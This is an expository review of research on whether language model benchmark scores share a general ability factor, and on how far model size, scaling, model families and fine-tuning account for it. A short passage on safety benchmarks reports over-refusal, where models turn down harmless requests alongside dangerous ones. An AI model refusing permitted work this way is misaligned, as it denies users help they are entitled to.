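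Haznitrama and colleagues argue that such benchmarks measure whether a model completes a task and not the basic abilities behind it. They created a benchmark called NeuroCognition by adapting three tests that psychologists use with people:

- **Raven's Progressive Matrices** tests abstract reasoning. The test taker sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, works out the rules and chooses among eight answers. In a text version, strings of characters replace the figures, and a rule might be that the number of vowels increases along each row.
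- **Spatial Working Memory** hides a token in one of several boxes. The test taker opens boxes until the token turns up, and a new token then appears in a box that has not held one. The score is the proportion of tokens found, reduced by the proportion of avoidable errors, such as reopening an empty box.
- **The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test** measures flexibility. The test taker matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row the rule changes without warning. Each completed rule earns 5 divided by the number of guesses it took, and the final score is the average over all the rules.

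The models could always see their earlier moves, so they didn't need to remember them. Eleven people took the second and third tests both with and without this help. The table gives their scores with it, on the harder versions. The human score for the Raven's images comes from earlier research. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
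| Raven's, images | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Spatial memory, text | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Spatial memory, images | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Card sorting, text | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Card sorting, images | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The best models roughly matched people on text but usually did worse with images. On the text version of Raven's, GPT-5 got 54% of the multiple-choice questions right, while nine people averaged 43%. On the image version, two of the ten models scored 10%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. All ten models date from 2025, so these scores may not hold for newer ones.

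People and models also made different errors. On the spatial test, people's average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, and they blamed most of their errors on forgetting. The models had this information from the start but often failed to use it. Neither automatic notes restating the position at every turn nor hints about the kinds of rules in Raven's significantly improved the models' scores. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse in the same conditions as people.

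### How far the new scores follow the general factor

Haznitrama and colleagues compared each model's average NeuroCognition score with its average on eleven benchmarks, the ten from the factor analysis and one with images. The correlation was 0.86. The 95% confidence interval is wide, about 0.50 to 0.97, because the comparison included only ten models, but even the lower end suggests that the new tests as a whole rank models much as standard benchmarks do.

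The image version of Raven's was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Qwen3-VL-235B had the best score of the ten models on these puzzles and one of the worst on card sorting. Random error is unlikely to be the main reason for the low correlation, since the test had 140 puzzles and scores ranged from 10% to 49%. However, the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Two models took the test with reasoning turned off because they otherwise used up their output limits.

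If the low correlation is real, tests like this one would weaken the general factor. The factor explains 75% of the variance in the ten standard benchmarks. Adding one test that is almost unrelated to it would lower that share to about 68%, and adding five would lower it to about 50%. If the five correlated strongly with one another, parallel analysis would probably find a second factor.

There is slight evidence for such a factor. Scores on the image version of Raven's correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual puzzles. But only six models had scores on both, and Gemini 3 Pro accounts for much of the correlation because it scored 31% on ARC-AGI 2 while the other five scored below 10%.

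Safety tests fit the one-factor pattern even less well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.10 among eight safety benchmarks. One version of parallel analysis gave two factors and another gave three, and the researchers concluded that there were at least two.

Doing well on some of the benchmarks appears to lower scores on others. Correlations among the refusal benchmarks averaged 0.78, but only after the researchers reversed the scores on a test of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). The reversal was probably needed because models that refuse more dangerous requests also refuse more harmless ones. A positive manifold is much less likely when the same behaviour raises scores on one test and lowers them on another, which seldom happens with tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming.

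## Testing whether the factor stands in for model size

Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count, and the factors in the 2023 studies also rose with size. Kearns argues that the factor in these analyses was largely a rediscovery of model size. Parameter count comes close to being a single number that predicts how well a language model will do on most tests. Psychologists developed factor analysis for people, who have no scaling laws because no comparable number describes a person's design.

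An ordinary factor model includes only test scores and unobserved factors, so if model size raises scores on every test, the variance due to size will probably appear as a general factor. Kearns compared factor models with and without a term for size and concluded that artificial general ability (AGA) "is best explained as a proxy for model scale".

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size and how much it was trained. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, names three main quantities: the number of parameters; the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words); and the training compute, the total arithmetic in the training run.

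The original scaling laws predicted the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Doubling the number of parameters might multiply the loss by 2^−α, for some positive α. With an α of 0.1, each doubling would reduce the loss by about 7%, whatever the starting size. Researchers therefore usually analyse the logarithm of size.

Benchmark scores need a different curve because they cannot exceed 100% and, on multiple-choice tests, seldom fall far below the guessing level. Kearns cites a 2024 study by Owen in which an S-shaped logistic curve gave the most accurate predictions. In Kearns's version, the expected score of a model with n parameters is:

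score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(log n − b)))

In this formula, c is the guessing level, b is the value of log n at which the score is halfway between guessing and 100%, and a is the steepness of the curve. Suppose each question on a test has four options, a is 1, and a model with 10 billion parameters is at the halfway point. That model would score 62.5%, while one with 1 billion parameters would score about 32% and one with 100 billion about 93%.

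### Adding size to a factor model

Kearns used the 4,395 models with complete results on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had results for 4,576 models when it closed in March 2025. The tests were 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when the creators selected them. In one subtask, the model has to detect sarcasm, and in another it has to name the shape that a piece of drawing code would produce.

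Model size alone accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in subtask scores (R² of 0.12 to 0.52).

Kearns's alternative to an ordinary factor model is the structured capabilities model:

B = L[w log n] + E

B is the table of scores, L contains the loadings, n is the list of parameter counts and E contains the errors. The equation resembles x = Lf + e but replaces the factor scores f with w log n. Each factor has a weight in w that determines how much it rises with model size.

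Read literally, the equation would give all models of the same size the same factor scores. Kearns explains that each factor score also has a residual, so the full relationship is:

f = w log n + residual

The structured model therefore predicts the factors from size. It does not subtract size from them.

Kearns fitted four factor models, each with five factors. Two used the scores as reported, which assumes straight-line relationships, and two used scores transformed to fit the logistic curve. One model in each pair included the size term. The table describes the main factors in three of the four models. In the table, shared variance means the variance that all five factors account for together.

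| | Reported scores, no size term | Transformed scores, no size term | Transformed scores, size term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of shared variance | 72%, 16% | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |
| R² with size, in the same order | 0.474, 0.419 | 0.534, 0.372, 0.385 | 0.379, 0.554, 0.416 |
| RMSEA | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.068 |

Kearns bases the argument on the contrast between the left and right columns. In the ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and scores on that factor were related to model size. The structured model had two large factors instead. Kearns inferred that including size showed the dominant factor was "illusory".

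But the left and right columns differ in both the size term and the transformation. The middle column separates their effects by using transformed scores without any information about size. The dominant factor is already gone there, and adding the size term changes the shares by no more than one percentage point. The two largest factors seem only to have switched order, since their shares are almost equal and their R² values are similar.

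The structured model did not separate ability from size either. One of its two large factors has an R² of 0.554 with model size, higher than the 0.474 for the factor that Kearns dismissed as a proxy for size.

### What the transformation does

The transformation reverses the logistic curve, so that a factor can have a straight-line relationship with the result. Apart from a shift and a change of units, which do not affect correlations, it is:

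transformed score = log((score − c) / (1 − score))

The transformation stretches differences in accuracy near the guessing level and near 100%. On a test with two options, going from 55% to 60% raises the transformed score by 0.81, while going from 75% to 80% raises it by 0.41. Eight of the 19 subtasks had two options.

Near the guessing level, small differences between models are mostly luck. A model that guesses on 250 two-option questions will typically score about 3 percentage points above or below 50%, so a gap of 5 points between two such models means little. The transformation widens that gap. It is also undefined for scores at or below the guessing level, so those scores must be adjusted first. The magnified noise can weaken the correlations between subtasks that many models fail and subtasks that most models can do, which would help to split a general factor.

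Still, there are good reasons to transform the scores. Their relationship with model size is curved, and factor models without size fitted better with transformed scores (RMSEA 0.062) than with the reported scores (0.088). The dominant factor in the reported scores may have been partly a product of assuming linear relationships. That would be a fair criticism of an ordinary factor analysis, but it would not show that the factor was model size.

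Difficulty might explain some of the new factors. Kearns describes the three main factors in the structured model by how they rise with size:

- The one that rises earliest has high loadings for counting objects and reading simple tables.
- The next has high loadings for sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes.
- The last to rise is mostly present in the largest models, and has high loadings for keeping track of objects that change places and for working out when events happened.

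Kearns interprets these as distinct capabilities. However, tests of similar difficulty can correlate more strongly with each other than with easier or harder tests, even if they all measure one ability. For example, an easy test can distinguish between two weak models that would both be guessing on a hard test. The transformation should in principle correct for this, but it cannot recover differences that a test never measured.

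### How rotation can hide a general factor

Kearns's percentages also depend on the choice of rotation, which is unrelated to model size. With more than one factor, many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations between tests equally well. Researchers use rotation to choose among these sets, usually favouring those in which each test loads strongly on only one or two factors.

Suppose ten tests fall into two groups of five. Tests in the same group correlate at 0.64, and tests in different groups at 0.48. One solution has a factor for each group, and each test loads at 0.8 on its group's factor. The two factors correlate at 0.75, because 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.48. Each factor accounts for half of the shared variance.

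A bifactor model would fit the same correlations exactly. Every test would load 0.69 on a general factor and 0.4 on a group factor. Tests in different groups would then correlate at 0.69², or about 0.48, and tests in the same group at 0.48 + 0.4², or 0.64. The general factor would account for 0.48 / 0.64, or 75%, of the shared variance.

Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, so shares of 41% and 36% are compatible with a strong general factor. The two large factors in the structured model both rise with model size, so they must correlate with each other unless their residuals offset the shared effect of size. Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.46, the product of the two factors' correlations with size (the square roots of 0.379 and 0.554).

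Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) faced the same ambiguity in *Sloth*, an earlier model that predicts underlying skills from size and training data. They proved that the observed data determine the skills only up to certain transformations, and chose a rotation that made the skills easy to interpret.

### Whether the AIC comparison is fair

Kearns's other argument is that the structured model explains the scores more economically. The measure is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises complexity:

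AIC = 2d − 2 ln(likelihood)

Here d is the number of quantities the researcher has to estimate, the likelihood is how probable the factor model makes the data, and a lower AIC is better. With transformed scores, the AIC was 222,038 without the size term and 218,743 with it. The five weights added by the size term raise the AIC by only 10 points, so a net drop of 3,295 is very large. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises complexity more heavily, also favoured the model with the size term.

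The comparison fairly tests whether size matters. The factor model without size is the same as the structured model with all five weights set to zero, and the AIC shows that they are not zero. But Ilić and Gignac had already reported that size was related to their factor. The improvement is roughly as large as we would expect if the factors predicted about half of the variance in log size, which is similar to the R² values in the table.

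Both of Kearns's versions have five factors and neither has a separate general factor, so the better AIC does not show that the general factor is illusory. A test of AGA would have to include size in both versions and a general factor in only one. The AIC also treats the 4,395 models as independent cases. Unlike Ilić and Gignac, Kearns did not remove near-copies, so the evidence is weaker than the figure of 3,295 suggests.

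The structured model was slightly worse by the usual measures of overall fit, as Kearns acknowledges. Adding the size term raised χ² by 580, from 1,547 to 2,127. Some increase was expected, because the structured model must also reproduce the relationship between size and each of the 19 subtasks with only five weights, but this adds only 14 degrees of freedom. Size therefore seems to affect some subtasks in ways that the five factors do not capture, although the small rise in RMSEA, from 0.062 to 0.068, suggests that the problem is modest.

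### Removing size from the correlations

A more direct approach is to remove the effect of size from each test and see how strongly the tests still correlate. The result is a partial correlation. If two tests A and B correlate at r, and their correlations with size are a and b, the formula is:

partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The product ab is the correlation that size alone would produce, just as the correlation between two tests that share only a single factor is the product of their loadings on it. The denominator adjusts for the smaller variance left after size is removed.

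In the 2024 study, the mean correlation between tests was 0.73. For size alone to produce this, each test would have to correlate with size at about 0.85, the square root of 0.73. If each test correlated with size at 0.6, size alone would produce a correlation of only 0.36, the square of 0.6. The partial correlation between tests, controlling for size, would then be (0.73 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.58, which is higher than the typical correlation between human mental tests.

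The tests' actual correlations with size in that study were probably lower than 0.6. The general factor correlated with size at 0.54, and the average test had a loading of 0.81 on the factor. If size affected the tests only through the factor, the average test would correlate with size at about 0.44. Controlling for size would then lower the mean correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67. The true reduction may be a little greater, since the relationship with size was curved.

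Before fitting the factor models, Kearns fitted a logistic curve for each subtask to predict scores from model size, then correlated the residuals. The mean rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A few pairs became slightly negatively correlated, but most of the positive manifold survived, and it was about as strong as the one in people.

Removing size also lowered the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance in the 19 tests. These figures must come from a slightly different correlation table, because a mean correlation of 0.64 among 19 tests implies a first eigenvalue of at least 12.5. Parallel analysis suggested five factors before size was removed and six after.

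Size contributed more to the correlation between subtasks than the fall from 0.64 to 0.48 suggests. The partial correlation formula implies that a typical subtask correlated about 0.55 with size. Squaring that gives about 0.31, so size accounted for nearly half of the original 0.64. This share is consistent with the R² of 0.474 between size and the dominant factor. The partial correlation is still as high as 0.48 because the formula divides the remaining 0.33 by the share of variance that size does not explain, about 0.69.

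Kearns points out that the R² between model size and the dominant factor, 0.474, is close to the highest R² between size and any single subtask, 0.52. That is a good reason to take size seriously. But if the factor were only a stand-in for size, the R² should be close to 1, because a factor that draws on thousands of questions has little random error. More than half of the variance in the factor has some other source.

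How much size contributes depends on which models researchers include. Size would explain none of the differences among models with exactly 7 billion parameters, but it could explain most of the differences among models that range from 100 million to a trillion. Kearns's models ranged from under 1 billion parameters to more than 140 billion.

### Parameter count and training compute

Kearns's argument could still be right if the rest of the factor reflects other aspects of scale. Parameter count leaves out the amount of training data. Developers can train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens or on 15 trillion, and the version trained on more data will usually do better on most tests. An analysis that controls only for parameter count would attribute this advantage to ability rather than scale.

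Training compute takes account of both. The usual estimate is:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

By this estimate, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, the same as training one with 70 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. The two models would not necessarily perform equally well.

A formula in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) helps explain why. It treats the shortfall in performance as the sum of two parts, one that shrinks as parameters increase and one that shrinks as training tokens increase. Adding parameters reduces only the first part. The scaling law for compute assumes that developers have chosen the best mix of parameters and tokens.

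Suppose the part of the shortfall due to model size halves with ten times the parameters, and the part due to data halves with ten times the tokens. Halving the whole shortfall then takes ten times as much of both, and so a hundred times the compute. Using all of that compute for more parameters would not reduce the part due to data.

Compute predicts general performance very well within a family of models, which is a set that one developer has trained in much the same way at different sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), the first principal component of benchmark scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute in each family, with an R² above 0.9.

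This is the best evidence for treating the component as a measure of scale, but it has limits. Models in one family differ in little besides scale, so the component can reflect little else. Many families also have only a few members, and a straight line easily fits three or four points. The relationship between compute and performance differs from family to family, so two models from different families can score differently on the component even with the same compute.

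The differences between developers and between individual models are large. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided the variance in scores among compute, release period, developer and factors specific to each model. Compute accounted for 32% of the variance across all the models and 45% among 122 models from major developers.

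These percentages are no higher than Kearns's R² for parameter count, but they are not directly comparable because Mertens and colleagues studied one benchmark, not a general factor. Their method also divides the credit between overlapping predictors, so compute on its own would probably account for more than 32%. Still, the result does not suggest that replacing parameter count with compute would explain nearly all of the differences between models.

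Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. That is a share of the best model's score in a given period, not of the differences between models, so it does little to explain why models' scores correlate.

Efficiency varied widely among models from the same developer. After adjusting for release period, the researchers compared models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency. The more efficient model performed as well as the other would have with 41 times as much compute. By their estimate of the effect of compute, this is roughly the difference between scoring 60% and 30% on MMLU-Pro. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the figure was 186 times. Possible reasons for the variation include fine-tuning, specialisation and experiments with training methods.

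The amount of training data does not always explain much of the difference in models' scores beyond what parameter count explains. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examined how well 41 open models understood that someone can hold a false belief. Parameter count, number of training tokens and instruction tuning together accounted for 44% of the variance in scores, and only parameter count had a statistically significant effect. The best model had 13 billion parameters, while others had more than twice as many. These results come from only one task, and training tokens might matter more for others.

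Maia Polo and colleagues criticised Burnell and colleagues' 2023 study for leaving out training data and model family. They analysed 12 benchmarks and made each skill depend on parameter count, training tokens and model family. The reasoning skill depended mainly on parameter count and only slightly on tokens, while the knowledge skill depended heavily on both.

If this is right, scale has at least two dimensions that affect test scores differently. In that case, a single general factor could not be identical to scale as a whole, although it could reflect what large models and heavily trained models share.

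Even the number of parameters can be ambiguous. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parameters are active for each token, so the active parameter count is much smaller than the total. A researcher who wants to control for size has to choose between the two counts, and the better choice may depend on the test.

### Models of unknown size

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts, so studies that control for size depend mostly on open models, which are usually less capable. Nobody can yet check directly whether the general factor still correlates with size among the best models.

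Estimates of a model's undisclosed size based on the price and speed of the service can be off by a factor of two or more. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer size from the facts models have stored. A model has to store a fact such as the year an obscure university opened, because it cannot work it out as it could the answer to an arithmetic problem, and its parameters can hold only so much. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

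Li wrote or collected 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest were about little-known places, institutions and computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). Li then used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

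The results for closed models have been unstable. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, who reran Li's code, reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion by correcting two problems:

- **Scoring:** Wrong answers counted as −1, and small models gave so many that their scores on the harder questions should have been negative. The code raised these scores to zero. Undoing this widened the gap between small and large open models, so a closed model's lead over the open ones translated into fewer extra parameters.
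- **Ambiguous questions:** About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key. Many named a researcher who shared a name with others in the same field.

They regard 1.5 trillion parameters as a sign of how sensitive the method is, not as a reliable estimate. Li's revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. It puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

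How often a model refuses to answer also affects the estimates. Li's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the fall to the later model's more frequent refusals, not to a smaller size.

Better estimates of model size from scores on factual questions would still not show whether AGA is a stand-in for size. Those scores are benchmark scores too, and would probably load on the general factor. A correlation between the factor and these estimates would therefore partly be a correlation between two sets of tests.

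### Which tests depend most on size

The open models in Li's study are more useful here because their sizes are known. Li compared the factual questions with four standard benchmarks, using developers' published scores. The last column shows how much scores rose for each later month of release among models of equal size.

| Benchmark | Models | R² with log size | Percentage points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
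| Li's factual questions | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

Some of the R² of 0.91 comes from how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them by which of six models of increasing size or capability could answer them, and dropped any that a weaker model got right but a stronger one got wrong. This favours questions on which larger models do better. But Benjamin and Lawrence found that the relationship between size and factual recall remained in every check they made, with an R² of 0.78 to 0.92.

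Two other studies found a strong relationship between size and factual recall. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports an R² of 0.79 for 16 models without a mixture-of-experts design. Llama models did better than expected for their size, and Gemma and Qwen models did worse. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), size accounted for 81% of the variance in factual knowledge but only about 50% of the variance in linguistic competence.

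Li's results partly support Kearns. The R² values for MMLU and GPQA Diamond correspond to correlations with size of 0.84 and 0.72. Size alone would make the two benchmarks correlate at 0.61, the product of these values, which is considerably higher than the average correlation between subtasks in Kearns's data.

If the general factor were only size, the tests most closely related to size should have the highest loadings on it. GPQA Diamond had the weakest relationship with size of the five tests in Li's comparison, yet it had the highest loading in Haznitrama and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. Gains over time are more direct evidence. Among models of equal size, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 24 percentage points over a year, which parameter count cannot explain.

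## Related models and fine-tuning as sources of the factor

The part of the general factor that model size does not explain may not reflect ability either. Correlations between tests depend on which models are in the sample, and most models on a public leaderboard are closely related to others on it.

### Why leaderboard models are not independent

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so most developers start from a published base model. They fine-tune it, merge it with another model by combining their parameters, or compress it by storing its parameters less precisely. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the resulting family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned versions of other models account for 21% of downloads, versions with further pretraining for 16% and compressed versions for 4%.

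Researchers can also infer models' descent from what they write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, a method that treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. The method works less well for chat models, because the first few characters of their replies are often just a conversational opening.

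Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, call the problem pseudo-replication. They analysed 4,281 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the version Kearns used. These models belonged to only 54 families by their broadest grouping, an average of 79 models each.

Statisticians have a formula for how much clustering of this kind reduces the effective size of a sample:

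effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of models, m is the number in each family and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between families. Hardy and colleagues' figures imply a ρ of about 0.17, leaving aside differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The 4,281 models would then provide about as much information as 300 independent ones, and confidence intervals should be almost four times as wide as the usual formulas give. Both estimates are rough because the formula applies to averages and assumes families of equal size.

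If every model on a leaderboard had ten identical copies, the correlations between benchmarks would stay the same but look more certain. They change when some model families have many more copies than others. For example, hundreds of fine-tunes of one weak model and one strong model would divide the sample into two large clusters.

### How two groups can create a correlation

Suppose half the models in a sample score near chance and the other half are competent. Within each group, scores on two tests are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. The competent group's average is 3 points higher on each test.

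Each group's average is then 1.5 points from the overall average. This adds 1.5², or 2.25, to the variance of each test, which was 1 within the groups. It also gives the two tests a covariance of 2.25, because the same models are in the higher group on both. The correlation across the whole sample is:

2.25 / (1 + 2.25) = 0.69

Twelve such tests would all correlate at 0.69 and would fit a one-factor model perfectly, with loadings of 0.83. The mean loading in Ilić and Gignac's study was 0.81. But the factor in this example would show only which group a model was in. It could not predict which of two competent models would do better on another test.

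The correlation depends heavily on the size of the gap. It would be 0.50 with a gap of two standard deviations and 0.20 with a gap of one.

The 2024 leaderboard data probably had an even larger gap on some tests. If two equal groups both have bell-shaped scores, the excess kurtosis is −2 times the square of the share of variance between the groups. The excess kurtosis is about −0.96 in the example, but it was between −1.47 and −1.64 on Ilić and Gignac's five history and knowledge tests, which implies that 86 to 91% of the variance was between groups. Group membership alone would make such tests correlate at 0.86 to 0.91.

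The three knowledge tests correlated even more strongly, at 0.98 to 0.99. If 90% of the variance was between clusters, a correlation of 0.98 requires a correlation of 0.80 within clusters. The tests therefore seem to have ranked models similarly within each cluster too. These estimates are rough, because scores with other distributions can have the same kurtosis. The evidence for clusters also comes from only those five tests.

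All five tests came from MMLU, and a threshold in how models learn to answer MMLU questions may explain the lower cluster. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among those trained before November 2023, scores stayed near the guessing level until training compute reached about 10²² operations, then rose with the logarithm of compute. Fine-tuning on 64,000 examples from other multiple-choice benchmarks lowered the threshold to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Many of the models at the guessing level may therefore have learned some of the answers but been unable to handle the format.

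A correlation can be a real feature of a sample and still come from a difference between two groups within it. In a class of six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds, height would correlate strongly with vocabulary, although neither affects the other. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people only with others of about the same age, but there is no agreed equivalent for language models.

### Six ways to arrange the factors

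Hardy and colleagues compared six factor structures using models' answers to individual questions rather than their total scores. The questions came from six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH Level 5 (difficult high-school mathematics problems), IFEval and MuSR. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and MuSR requires combining several pieces of information without strict formal logic.

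The benchmarks had more than 20,000 questions in total, too many for one factor analysis. So Hardy and colleagues drew a small random sample from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to it, and repeated this 400 times. They also measured how well each structure predicted answers they had held back.

| Structure | What it assumes | RMSEA | AUC | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One factor per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
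| General factor only | One factor for all the questions | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Higher-order | A general factor that acts through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated factors | One factor per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor | A general factor and uncorrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Correlated bifactor | A general factor and benchmark factors that can correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

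The AUC is the probability that a structure assigns a higher chance of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The mean error is the average gap between the predicted probability of a correct answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure because it predicted well and fitted the correlations well. The correlated bifactor structure fitted the correlations even better but predicted much worse, which suggests that it was fitting noise.

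The independent factors had the same AUC as the bifactor structure, so the predictions alone are not evidence for a general factor. A model's other answers on GPQA are enough to predict its next answer on GPQA, without any link to MATH. But independent factors imply no correlation between benchmarks, so they fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.34 compared with 0.84 for the bifactor structure. A general factor alone had an AUC of 0.90, so a single number for each model predicted answers on six quite different benchmarks nearly as well as seven numbers did.

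Even the bifactor structure did not meet the usual standards on two measures of fit. Its CFI was 0.84 (the standard is at least 0.95), and its SRMR was 0.11 (the standard is at most 0.08). All six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related.

Some of the bifactor structure's advantage came from its flexibility. Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, so that the benchmark factors no longer meant anything, and refitted the structures. The CFI of the bifactor structure fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, still above the 0.76 for a general factor alone. Random groups thus produced nearly half of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that bifactor models can exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether this also happens with language models.

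### How much contributors and size matter

Hardy and colleagues also divided the variance in benchmark scores among four sources and their combinations. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%. The contributor accounted for 8.6%, the architecture for 4.2%, and the deployment type, which covers fine-tuning, merging and numerical precision, for 1.9%. A contributor is roughly a Hugging Face account, although the researchers also separated models that were no longer available.

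The contributor accounts for 8.6% of the total variance in scores, but nearly a third of the variance that matters to the general factor. Benchmark difficulty affects all models alike, so it cannot make scores correlate across models. The variance that matters comes from sources that raise or lower a model's scores on every benchmark, which add up to about 27% of the total.

Some of the contributor effect is probably due to size, because some contributors upload larger models than others. After controlling for size and deployment type, the contributor accounted for about 3% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities. Hardy and colleagues think the contributor effect partly reflects better training, such as a better data mix or more compute. A training method that improved performance on everything would create a general factor even among models of the same size. But the data are observational,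 and the researchers warn against treating the contributor effect as causal.

The study links about 40% of the variance in scores to model size. That figure includes both the average relationship between size and scores and variation in how much size matters for different benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types. The average relationship alone accounts for 13.5% of the variance, or 26% after removing differences in benchmark difficulty.

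More than half of that 40% would remain even if all the models were the same size. The calculation uses the logarithm of the parameter count in billions, so its zero point is a model with 1 billion parameters. The average model is well above that size. If two contributors' scores rise with size at different rates, they will already differ at the average size, and the calculation includes that difference in the effect of size. The smaller percentages are therefore a better guide to how much size matters.

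### The reliability of the size slope

A slope is the amount by which scores rise with each tenfold increase in parameters. Hardy and colleagues define the reliability of a slope as:

reliability = average slope² / (average slope² + variance of the slopes)

The reliability of the slope was 0.53 for the reported benchmark scores and 0.97 for the general factor. The standard deviation of the slopes for benchmark scores was 94% of the average slope, so scores in some settings rose almost twice as fast as average and in others hardly at all. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 30% of this variation, contributors for 17% and architectures for 13%.

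The contrast between 0.53 and 0.97 is less dramatic than it looks, and Hardy and colleagues note that the figures are not directly interchangeable. The 0.53 reflects variation between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types. The general factor combines all the benchmarks, so variation between them cannot affect its slope in the same way. The researchers describe the 0.97 in one place as stability across contributors and in another as stability across samples of questions. Their published code lets contributors differ in average ability but not in slope, which fits the second description better. The 0.97 therefore mainly means that a different selection of questions from the same benchmarks would give almost the same slope.

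The next table shows how each factor in the bifactor structure was related to model size and to the use of a chat template, which presents a question as a turn in a conversation. Instruction-tuned models usually need such a template. The reliability of each slope or effect is in brackets.

| Factor | Tenfold increase in size | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 1.05 (0.97) | −0.22 (0.86) |
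| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 (0.57) | 0.08 (0.19) |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.13 (0.18) | 0.29 (0.86) |
| GPQA | 0.07 (0.20) | −0.66 (0.44) |
| MuSR | 0.04 (0.07) | −1.03 (0.47) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.05) |
| IFEval | −0.08 (0.39) | 1.82 (0.99) |

Apart from the general factor, only the MMLU-Pro factor rose substantially with model size. This is consistent with other evidence that large models have an extra advantage on tests of knowledge. The MuSR slope was close to zero, though Hardy and colleagues report it as slightly positive in their results table and slightly negative in their discussion.

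Larger models usually do better on GPQA, but only by about as much as their higher general factor scores would predict, so the slope for GPQA is nearly zero. Because the general factor may itself include reasoning, this slope does not justify Hardy and colleagues' suggestion that increasing size brings diminishing returns for complex reasoning. The GPQA factor was also hard to measure, with a reliability of only about 0.29.

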